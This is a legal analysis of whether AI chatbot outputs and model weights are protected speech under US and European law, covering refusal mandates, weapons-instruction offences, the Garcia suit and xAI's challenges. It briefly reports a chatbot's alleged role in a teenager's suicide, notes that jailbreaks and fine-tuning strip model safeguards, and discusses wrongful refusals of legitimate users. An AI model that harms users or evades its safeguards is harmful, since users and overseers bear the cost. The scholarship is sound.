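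Corporations have speech rights even though they are not human, but Salib argues that this does not support speech rights for AI models, because a corporation only passes on the rights of the people in it. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the foreign affiliates of American organisations had no First Amendment rights, because they were foreign organisations operating abroad. Barthold favours protecting AI outputs but bases the case for it on people's rights, not on "free speech for chatbots".

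### The listener

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think it may be hard to decide whether developers have speech rights in AI outputs, especially outputs no human could predict. But they think courts may not need to decide this, because users have a right to receive speech, and that right could be enough to protect the output.

The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was due to receive a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued instead. The Supreme Court struck down the card requirement because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights. The Chinese publisher had no such rights, or at least none that the Court relied on.

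Barthold also cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court held that a man could keep obscene films at home, partly because the Constitution protects the right to receive information. *Smith v. California* (1959) is especially relevant to AI companies. Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even one they had never read. The Court reasoned that booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books and that the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold uses this reasoning to answer the argument that readers are entitled only to whatever remains after the government has regulated the source.

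Atkinson and colleagues argue that a language model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech, and users have a weak right to receive it or none. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes this point by comparing the output to the crash of a falling tree, which does not make the tree a speaker even if someone hears it. But a chatbot's answer, unlike a crash, can contain an argument, such as one about taxes. If chatbot answers were no more protected than noise, a government could order every chatbot to state that an election was stolen, and users would have little basis for a First Amendment objection. Salib avoids this result by accepting that outputs are very much like speech and that people benefit from reading them. Salib and Barthold disagree about how much protection the reader gets when no speaker has rights.

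### How strictly courts protect listeners alone

Salib relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, was invited to speak at Stanford, but the government refused him entry under a law barring advocates of world communism. The Supreme Court accepted that Mandel had no right to enter the country and that the American professors who had invited him had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. It still ruled for the government, because the government needed only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. If a court reviewed AI safety laws this way, almost any good-faith law against weapons instructions would survive.

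Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* is really about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. Salib responds with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation. Both cases involved immigration, but Salib thinks the results differed because the organiser already lived in the United States and so had speech rights. Another possible explanation is that American law has long treated deporting a resident as more serious than refusing entry to a visitor.

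Salib also cites an example from outside immigration law, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974). California prisons had barred journalists from choosing which inmates to interview face to face, because the attention made some inmates too influential. The Court found that prisoners had no right to such interviews and upheld the rule without requiring a compelling interest. But judges defer to prison officials, as they do to immigration officials. Salib's two main examples of weak listener rights both come from settings where the government usually wins, and neither resembles an adult reading an AI's answer at home.

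*Lamont* resembles that, so Salib has to distinguish it. He reads it as a case about privacy and compelled speech, since the law made people identify themselves as readers of communist literature. The opinion partly supports him, because the Court said it was ruling on the narrow ground that the addressee had to make a written request. But the Court also described the injury as one to the addressee's First Amendment rights, which is hard to reconcile with a pure privacy reading. Barthold, for his part, concedes that *Kleindienst* is "a wash" and leaves it off the list of supporting cases. *Lamont* also does not establish which tier of scrutiny a modern court should use, because the justices did not apply one.

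In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because consumers had an interest in the information. Courts now usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws on truthful advertising. The comparison is weak evidence for AI, since advertising is less protected for other reasons too, but it suggests that a court could choose a standard between the one in *Kleindienst* and strict scrutiny.

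The hardest problem for Salib's approach is political control of AI outputs. Salib wants lawmakers to be even-handed and to police factual accuracy, not opinions. Yet the law in *Kleindienst* excluded people from the country for advocating one political doctrine, and the Court let the government enforce it. A standard taken from that case would do little to stop an administration from banning chatbot answers that favour its opponents. A court could fix this by reviewing safety rules leniently while strictly prohibiting viewpoint discrimination, but it would need a source other than *Kleindienst* for that prohibition.

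Listener rights can also support regulation. In CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, Inyoung Cheong argues that people have a right to form their ideas without manipulation, and that this right should allow limits on AI systems that exploit users' weaknesses. Under the state action doctrine, a user could not enforce such a right against a private company. A state could defend such limits by citing this right, but it would face the objection from *Moody* that the government may not rearrange private speech to create what it considers a better mix.

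### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first US ruling on chatbot output left most of these questions open. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) notes that the company compared the conversations to a player's exchanges with video game characters.

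On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, including the wrongful death claim. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On the First Amendment, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She reasoned that the company had offered analogies without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, and she relied on Barrett's question about human choice. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website, but that right could help the company only if the output was speech.

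Akin Gump's headline overstates the ruling, because Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected and could have changed her mind with more evidence. She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait to appeal, so FIRE asked for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the case, and Conway's order does not bind other judges.

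Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that Garcia's claim should have faced strict scrutiny because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. This argument is convincing for the messages themselves, but less so for the complaint that the app lacked safeguards for children, which a court could assess without objecting to any particular message. Lyons accepts that companies could still be liable for defamation and other unprotected speech, as does Volokh (2024) in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*.

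No later US decision appears to have settled whether chatbot output is speech. A suit over the shooting at Florida State University could produce the next ruling. In it, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject a First Amendment defence.

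### Europe

European courts have said little about whether an algorithm can produce speech. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) suggests that liability law is one reason. The EU exempted online services from responsibility for their users' content on the assumption that their role was technical and passive. A company that claimed to be an editor would have put that exemption at risk. American platforms faced less of this risk because their statutory immunity does not depend on being passive.

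Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives freedom of expression to "everyone", and the Strasbourg court has applied it to companies. Extending it to an AI system would be much harder, since only a victim of a violation can complain to the court. Bassini therefore starts with the listener's right. This right is easier to establish than in the United States because Article 10 expressly includes the freedom to "receive" information and ideas, whereas American judges had to infer it. Article 10 covers entertainment as well as politics, so chatbot fiction would probably qualify.

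Listeners can win a free expression case, as they did in *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). A Turkish court had blocked all of YouTube because of ten web pages, and three law academics complained that they had lost access to material they used. The order was not directed at them, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted them as victims. It found a violation because Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire site. Bassini infers that the court could similarly review a law limiting what generative AI may produce, as a restriction on the people who would have read the output. This would extend existing case law, since *Cengiz* concerned videos that people had made and uploaded.

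Bassini finds no good reason to exclude AI-generated content from free speech coverage in either Europe or the United States. Coverage constrains European governments much less, though. A European government could admit that a ban on nerve agent recipes restricts users' right to receive information, then defend the ban as a proportionate way to protect public safety. An American government that made the same admission might already face strict scrutiny. This difference helps explain why American scholars have written far more than European scholars about the authorship of chatbot answers.

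European courts also filter claims through the rule about victims. One of the *Cengiz* applicants, Yaman Akdeniz, had brought an earlier complaint about Turkey's blocking of two music websites. The Strasbourg court rejected it in 2014, partly because he could easily listen to music elsewhere. The court treated YouTube differently in *Cengiz* because it carried material that the academics could not readily find on other sites. A user who loses one chatbot's answers while a dozen similar chatbots remain available may be closer to Akdeniz's position in the music case than in the YouTube case.

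## Rules on what a model may say, including dangerous instructions

If a chatbot's answer counts as speech, a law against dangerous answers must satisfy rules that courts made for people who address crowds, write manuals or teach classes. American rules mostly depend on what the speaker meant to bring about, so sharing instructions for a crime is usually legal unless the person sharing them intends or knows of a criminal use. Some European countries require less proof of a criminal purpose to punish people for keeping or circulating instructions, and rely on defences to protect researchers and journalists.

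### American law on instructions

The best-known American rule on dangerous speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally where he talked of possible "revengeance" against the government, and Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court found that a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later" did not meet the test's imminence requirement.

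Weapons instructions would rarely meet the *Brandenburg* test, because they need not urge anyone to do anything and a reader may take months to act on them. Prosecutors therefore rely on the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, which covers solicitation, conspiracy and helping a criminal with words, such as telling a burglar the code to a safe. This exception usually depends on intent too. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate specific unlawful acts.

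The leading case on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired him to inherit the boy's medical settlement. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin, and followed much of its advice. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not meet the *Brandenburg* test, but the Fourth Circuit reversed, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help with murder.

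Paladin had made the case easier by conceding, to get an early ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders. It presumably thought the First Amendment protected the book anyway. The Fourth Circuit added that a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book and its marketing. But it accepted that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresees that some reader will misuse a book. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling *Hit Man*, so no jury decided what it had intended.

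In 1999, Congress included a similar limit in section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, Title 18. The section covers anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information on how to do so. Prosecutors must prove that the person either intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or knew that the recipient intended to use it for one. A chemistry lecturer who explains explosive reactions to a class without that intent or knowledge does not commit this offence. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

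### Intent and language models

These tests fit language models badly. Dangerous answers usually appear despite the developer's efforts, as Salib points out, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model itself to intend harm. *Brandenburg* also requires imminence, whereas a safety law has to take effect long before anyone is close to an attack. Salib finds the same difficulty over the speaker's state of mind in other exceptions. To convict someone of making a threat, for example, a prosecutor has to prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how threatening the words were.

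The user may well have criminal intent, and prosecutors can charge a user who takes real steps towards an attack, but a refusal mandate applies to the developer. *Rice* would probably cover a company that advertised its model to poisoners. A company that trains its model to refuse, but whose model still helps a few determined users, is more like the publisher of a chemistry textbook.

The knowledge provision of section 842(p) comes closer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to bomb an office and asks how to do it. A human teacher who answered him would commit the offence. But the chatbot is not a person in law, and nobody at the company has read the message. If monitoring software flagged the conversation, and an employee read it and left the account open, prosecutors could argue that the company knew about the plan when the chatbot next answered him. However, a safety law that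 worked this way would create a bad incentive, because companies would have a reason to monitor their users less.

A legislature could instead drop intent and rely on how severe the harm would be. In a 2005 article on crime-facilitating speech, Eugene Volokh proposed letting governments restrict speech that helps people cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. The Supreme Court has not adopted this idea, and *Stevens*, the animal cruelty case, makes new exceptions difficult to establish. Intent also distinguishes a textbook from a murder manual when both contain the same paragraph. A law without an intent requirement needs another way to protect the textbook, such as covering only a short list of weapons or only instructions above a certain level of practical detail.

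### British, German and French offences

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. Such information would include a bomb manual but not a railway timetable, even though a bomber might use both.

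A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence under section 58, which since 2019 has expressly counted journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v G*, a prisoner said he had collected material on explosives only to provoke the prison staff, and the Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse. In *Jobe v. United Kingdom* (2011), the Strasbourg court ruled a free expression complaint about section 58 inadmissible, partly because the offence applied only to people without a reasonable excuse.

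Section 91 of Germany's Criminal Code, in force since 2009, mainly restricts the circulation of instructions for serious violence that endangers the state. It is an offence to promote such instructions or make them accessible to someone else if the circumstances are likely to encourage others to commit the violence, unless the act serves research, teaching, art, civic education, news reporting or similar purposes. Obtaining the instructions is an offence only if the person does so in order to commit such violence. The maximum sentence for either offence is three years in prison.

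Suppose a doctoral student downloads a bomb manual for a thesis on extremism. She would need the research defence in Britain, but in Germany she would commit no offence under section 91 because she is not planning an attack.

French judges have gone further in requiring intent. In 2016 France made it a crime to regularly consult websites that promote terrorism. The Constitutional Council struck the offence down in February 2017, reasoning that the authorities already had other powers against people preparing attacks and that the offence did not require any intention to commit one. Parliament passed a revised version within weeks, and the Council struck that down in December. Courts applying proportionality review can therefore strike down an offence based on access to information, even when the subject is terrorism.

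All these offences fit the user of a chatbot better than its developer. A British user who obtains bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and saves them possesses a record under section 58, regardless of who or what wrote it. It is less clear who would be criminally responsible for producing the instructions. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, raised the same problem in 2024 about chatbots that encourage terrorism, since only a person can commit that offence. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, only the individuals in it. A European government that wants models to refuse such requests therefore needs to impose a separate regulatory duty, as an American government does.

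### *Chiles v. Salazar* and AI advice

A US law requiring AI models to refuse certain requests would have to comply with *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026. Colorado had banned conversion therapy for minors but expressly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight of the nine justices, treated this difference as viewpoint discrimination, which he said governments must "nearly always" avoid. Den Haese's *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny instead of striking the law down itself.

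Colorado had argued that states have a long tradition of regulating "substandard care". Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, not opinions, and that malpractice suits require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury. A state will therefore struggle to avoid strict review by calling a chatbot's medical or legal advice a substandard professional service. Letting injured users sue would be safer for the state, because they would have to prove harm. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will weaken defences based on professional speech in other disputes over medical regulation.

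*Chiles* may be more useful to a state that regulates weapons instructions. Gorsuch accepted that a law can restrict speech integral to unlawful conduct, but he found no close causal link between Chiles's counselling and any separately unlawful act. Making a chemical weapon is separately unlawful, so a state could argue that instructions for making one have such a link. The developer would reply that courts have usually applied this exception to speakers who meant to help with a crime.

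Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote that a content-based, viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". As in *Reed*, she wanted to reserve strict scrutiny for laws that may be aimed at suppressing ideas. She noted that the Court has often relaxed its review of other content-based laws, as it did for a trademark restriction in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). She thought relaxed review might also apply to viewpoint-neutral rules on what doctors and counsellors say to patients.

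Kagan's approach would help the drafters of AI safety laws considerably. Neither a ban on instructions for nerve agents nor a rule that stops chatbots from acting as therapists, like the one Illinois adopted in 2025, takes sides in a public debate. But a law that let chatbots affirm a teenager's gender identity and not question it would repeat Colorado's mistake of taking a side. Only two justices signed the concurrence, though, and the majority repeated that strict scrutiny is the general rule for content-based laws.

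Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have reviewed the law more leniently because she thought it regulated medical treatment and burdened speech only incidentally. She noted that Chiles remained free to defend conversion therapy in public. Kagan objected that the dissent was "collapsing" the distinction between viewpoint-based and content-based rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*. Jackson's reasoning would help states regulate AI therapy, but it would be less useful for regulating a chatbot that answers general questions, because it depends on a licensed professional treating a patient.

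A law that forbids a chatbot to encourage suicide but lets it discourage suicide favours one view, even if that view is sensible. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide but upheld the ban on "assisting" it, even where the assistance consisted of words. If other courts follow that distinction, a state can more easily require chatbots to withhold instructions for suicide than arguments in favour of it.

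### A narrow refusal mandate

Suppose a law requires developers of frontier models to take reasonable steps to make their models refuse requests for instructions that would materially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon capable of killing large numbers of people. The law exempts general science and lets models answer verified researchers.

If an American court regarded the outputs as protected speech, it would find this law content-based, because the duty depends on the subject of the request. The existing exceptions would probably not apply, since the law requires no proof of anyone's intent. The court would therefore apply strict scrutiny, unless it accepted Kagan's approach or the argument from *Chiles* about separately unlawful acts. Preventing mass killing is a compelling interest, but the state would still have to prove that AI models add to the danger.

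The case would then depend on whether the law is narrowly tailored. The developer would propose less restrictive measures, such as punishing users who misuse the answers, making companies pay for the harm, or controlling the sale of dangerous materials. Salib argues that liability after the fact cannot adequately deter a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for the damage from a pandemic. Punishing users is similarly weak against an attacker who expects to die. Salib also explains that the state cannot simply order companies to build safe model weights, because nobody can reliably tell from the weights alone whether a model is safe, so the law has to address what the model produces. Controls on materials are a stronger alternative, and the state would have to show that they leave a serious gap.

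The state's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the one case in which Thomas thought a speech law had passed strict scrutiny. The law banned giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even advice on resolving disputes peacefully. But it applied only to help for those groups, while a refusal mandate affects everyone who uses the model. Salib thinks a ban on only the most dangerous outputs might survive. That seems right if the state can prove the danger and the exemptions work.

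A mandate this narrow may not prevent much, though, because users often get around refusals with clever prompts (jailbreaking). Salib therefore argues for a "buffer zone" that would extend the law to models that help someone make tear gas or rat poison, since such a model might also help make something deadlier. He doubts that the buffer zone would survive strict scrutiny and cites *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the case about software filters. A state could use the less dangerous requests only to test a model's safeguards, without punishing individual answers. This would restrict less speech, but if failing the test kept the model off the market, the state would face the objections to licensing instead.

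A European court would accept public safety as a legitimate aim. The mandate would also pass suitability, even if some skilled users could jailbreak the model. At the necessity stage, the developer would argue that criminal law already punishes people who prepare attacks. The government would answer that punishment afterwards works less well, and it would probably win. The research exemption matters most here, because without it the developer could argue that exempting verified researchers would provide the same safety with less harm to science. If the government won on necessity, balancing would probably not change the result, because few people have a legitimate reason to want a working recipe for a mass-casualty weapon.

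The buffer zone would probably have a better chance in Europe, where judges give lawmakers some latitude about uncertain facts. But a farmer with a legitimate question about rat poison could cite the Luxembourg court's warning about indiscriminate filters in the Polish copyright case. The result would depend on how the court balanced the competing interests, and especially on how many legitimate users the model turned away. A government could improve its chances by requiring developers to measure wrongful refusals and give users a way to contest them.

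### A mandate against "harmful" content

Now suppose the law instead requires models to refuse all "harmful" content and lets a regulator decide what that means.

In the United States, this mandate could fail as soon as a court classified it. If the regulator treated arguments against vaccination as harmful but not arguments for it, the law would discriminate by viewpoint, which *Chiles* makes almost impossible to defend. If the regulator stayed neutral, the law would still be content-based, and the state would struggle to name a compelling interest that covers both insults and explosives. The law would also fail narrow tailoring, because the narrow mandate could address the worst dangers while restricting far less speech. A challenger could also argue that "harmful" is too vague to enforce.

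In Europe, the mandate would probably fail before a court reached the four stages of proportionality, because one undefined word gives developers and users too little warning of what the law forbids. A government could fix that by publishing a detailed code, but the code would then have to pass the necessity and balancing stages. Refusals to express lawful political or religious opinions would be difficult to defend at those stages, since Article 10 protects ideas that offend people.

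A European court might strike down even a much clearer duty, as France's Constitutional Council did in 2020. The Avia law gave social media platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a user reported it, and threatened them with heavy fines. The Council found this restriction neither necessary nor proportionate because platforms would have an incentive to remove lawful posts as well. A refusal mandate that also covered lawful content would be harder to defend, particularly if the developer faced fines for missed refusals and none for excessive ones.

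### xAI's challenges in Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's company xAI has already challenged state laws with arguments like these. On April 9, 2026, it sued Colorado over SB 24-205, a law meant to prevent AI discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. xAI argued that the law forced developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's speech claims, which are that the law compels speech, discriminates by content and viewpoint, and burdens users' speech.

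The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Its own complaint relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado's attorney general, xAI and the department then jointly asked the court to pause the case. In their motion, which StateScoop quotes, the attorney general said he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it.

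On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the joint request to suspend the deadlines. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order as blocking enforcement. On May 14 Colorado's governor signed a much narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it drops many of the disputed provisions. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the lawsuit was still pending in October and enforcement remained suspended while the attorney general prepared a hearing on the new rules.

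xAI therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on free speech. Its argument against the original law was mixed. Colorado could have said that it was regulating decisions about applicants and tenants, and that discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a manager or a computer does it. xAI had a better argument about the law's definition of discrimination, which excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. That exclusion made it easier to claim that Colorado preferred one side of a political dispute. But even a win on that point would tell a court little about a refusal mandate for weapons.

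Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology is closer to an output control. It covers technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them, and it carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban was content-based and too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) also criticised the law as not narrowly tailored. Minnesota disagreed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

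On September 4, the federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment and also found no irreparable harm. But US courts usually treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. The Eighth Circuit could uphold the order because of the delay alone, without deciding whether Minnesota may ban the images.

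## Model weights, release restrictions and licences before deployment

A duty to refuse dangerous requests loses much of its value once anyone can download the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explains that people can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) and then distribute the altered model freely. Legislators who worry about this can act earlier by controlling the training of a model, the sale of access through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's computers), or the publication of weights for anyone to download. A US court reviewing a ban on publication would first have to decide whether weights are speech, which no US court appears to have done.

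### Code that both expresses and functions

Programmers write source code in languages that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, which people rarely read. Unlike source code or object code, model weights are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model performs well. Another program uses those numbers to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers can publish the programs and keep the weights secret.

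US law on code comes largely from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. Export rules treated encryption software as a munition, and the State Department refused to let him publish either. A federal district court ruled for Bernstein. It compared source code to mathematical and musical notation and thought even object code was protected language. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit also ruled for him, but only on source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", and that the code kept its protection even though a computer could also run it.

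That appeal ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government settled before that panel could rule (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts still cite the opinion, and campaigners often shorten it to "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks it supports only the claim that something can be speech even though it is code.

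In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

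*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program, posted online by Eric Corley's hacker magazine, that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit readily accepted that code is speech, remarking that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as a novel in English. But it ruled against Corley, treating the ban on distributing the program as content-neutral because it was aimed at what the program did to DVDs, and upholding it under intermediate scrutiny.

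A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the same court had found that some software was not speech. The defendants sold a program that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures, and told customers to obey the signals without thinking. The court reasoned that the signals worked on customers almost as commands work on a machine, so the government could require the sellers to register.

The Defense Distributed case is the closest to a dispute over model weights, because it concerned files that let anyone make a weapon at home. In 2013 the State Department told the Texas company to take down its files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The company sued, and a district judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the files but refused to suspend the export rule behind the order. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal 2–1. It found that the risk to national security outweighed a temporary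 loss of speech rights, and it declined to say whether the company was likely to win its case. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the rule was a prior restraint. The government settled in 2018, and several states sued to stop the settlement, but those suits were mainly about administrative law.

Courts have been fairly willing to call code speech, but also to let governments restrict it. Even if a developer proved that weights are speech, a court might apply only intermediate scrutiny to the restriction, as the court did in Corley.

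### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are generally not speech, because people do not use them to express ideas to each other. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights to show the difference. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He also rejects the argument that weights are speech because people can learn from them, since that would make every object speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock.

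Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. First, a ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as a government could not ban the sale of a video game by calling it object code. But most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The *O'Brien* test for expressive conduct would then apply, and he expects the government would usually win.

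Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct, as do Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. The court only declined to rule on object code, so the comparison supports their view of weights less than they suggest.

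Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues almost the reverse. He sees algorithms as instructions, which courts usually review under *O'Brien*, but a language model's weights as data that encode a huge collection of human speech the developer has selected and arranged. *Moody* protects the curation of other people's posts, and Paradis thinks it should protect this curation too. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so he thinks the weights carry a point of view. He does not think it matters that nobody can read them, because nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, and the First Amendment still protects the music.

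The CD comparison is weaker than it looks, because playing a CD reproduces the recording someone put on it, while running a model produces answers that nobody wrote and that may contradict each other. Paradis accepts that models abstract their data much further than a CD does, but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes this difference matter. His point about curation is better. It would be a strong argument against a law that told developers which political texts to leave out of the training data, but it is less relevant to a law that restricts a model because it can break into computers. Paradis also limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model gets only whatever protection scientific data gets, so his argument would not help the developer of a specialised biology model.

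In a 2024 comment to the US government, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Scientists need weights to study how a model works internally and to check each other's results. Rozenshtein replies that weights might resemble seismograph readings, which are also hard to understand in raw form, but that people mainly use weights to run the model. Researchers could still publish their papers and source code. This reply is a good answer to the general claim that weights are speech, but it is less convincing for a scientist who shares a small, harmless model with colleagues. She might win an as-applied challenge even if a facial challenge failed.

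A court might well avoid the question by assuming that weights are partly expressive and applying intermediate scrutiny, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley*. That approach requires a content-neutral law, and the developer can fairly object that a language model's function is to produce text, whereas the DVD program's was to unlock a disc. Mark and Scher acknowledge this difficulty. If a state restricts weights because the model can explain how to make a pathogen, the law may depend on the content of the explanation. The comparison with *Corley* is much closer if the state restricts them because the model can carry out a cyberattack.

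Function also matters in European copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, because the technical function of each number dictates its form, though the EU's database right might cover them. This does not settle whether Article 10 of the Convention covers publishing weights, because Article 10 does not require expression to be original.

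The Strasbourg court has interpreted Article 10 widely enough that it might not need to decide whether weights are expression. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), it held that the article covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as the content. In 2013 it accepted that Article 10 covered the running of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, but rejected the founders' complaint because their convictions for copyright offences were proportionate. If the court treated sharing weights the same way, the developer could easily show that Article 10 applied, and the case would depend on the government's reasons for the restriction.

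### Prior restraint and *The Progressive*

A licence requirement is a problem in US law even when the government could punish the same speech afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Court said the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraints on publication, and it allowed only narrow exceptions, such as barring the publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime.

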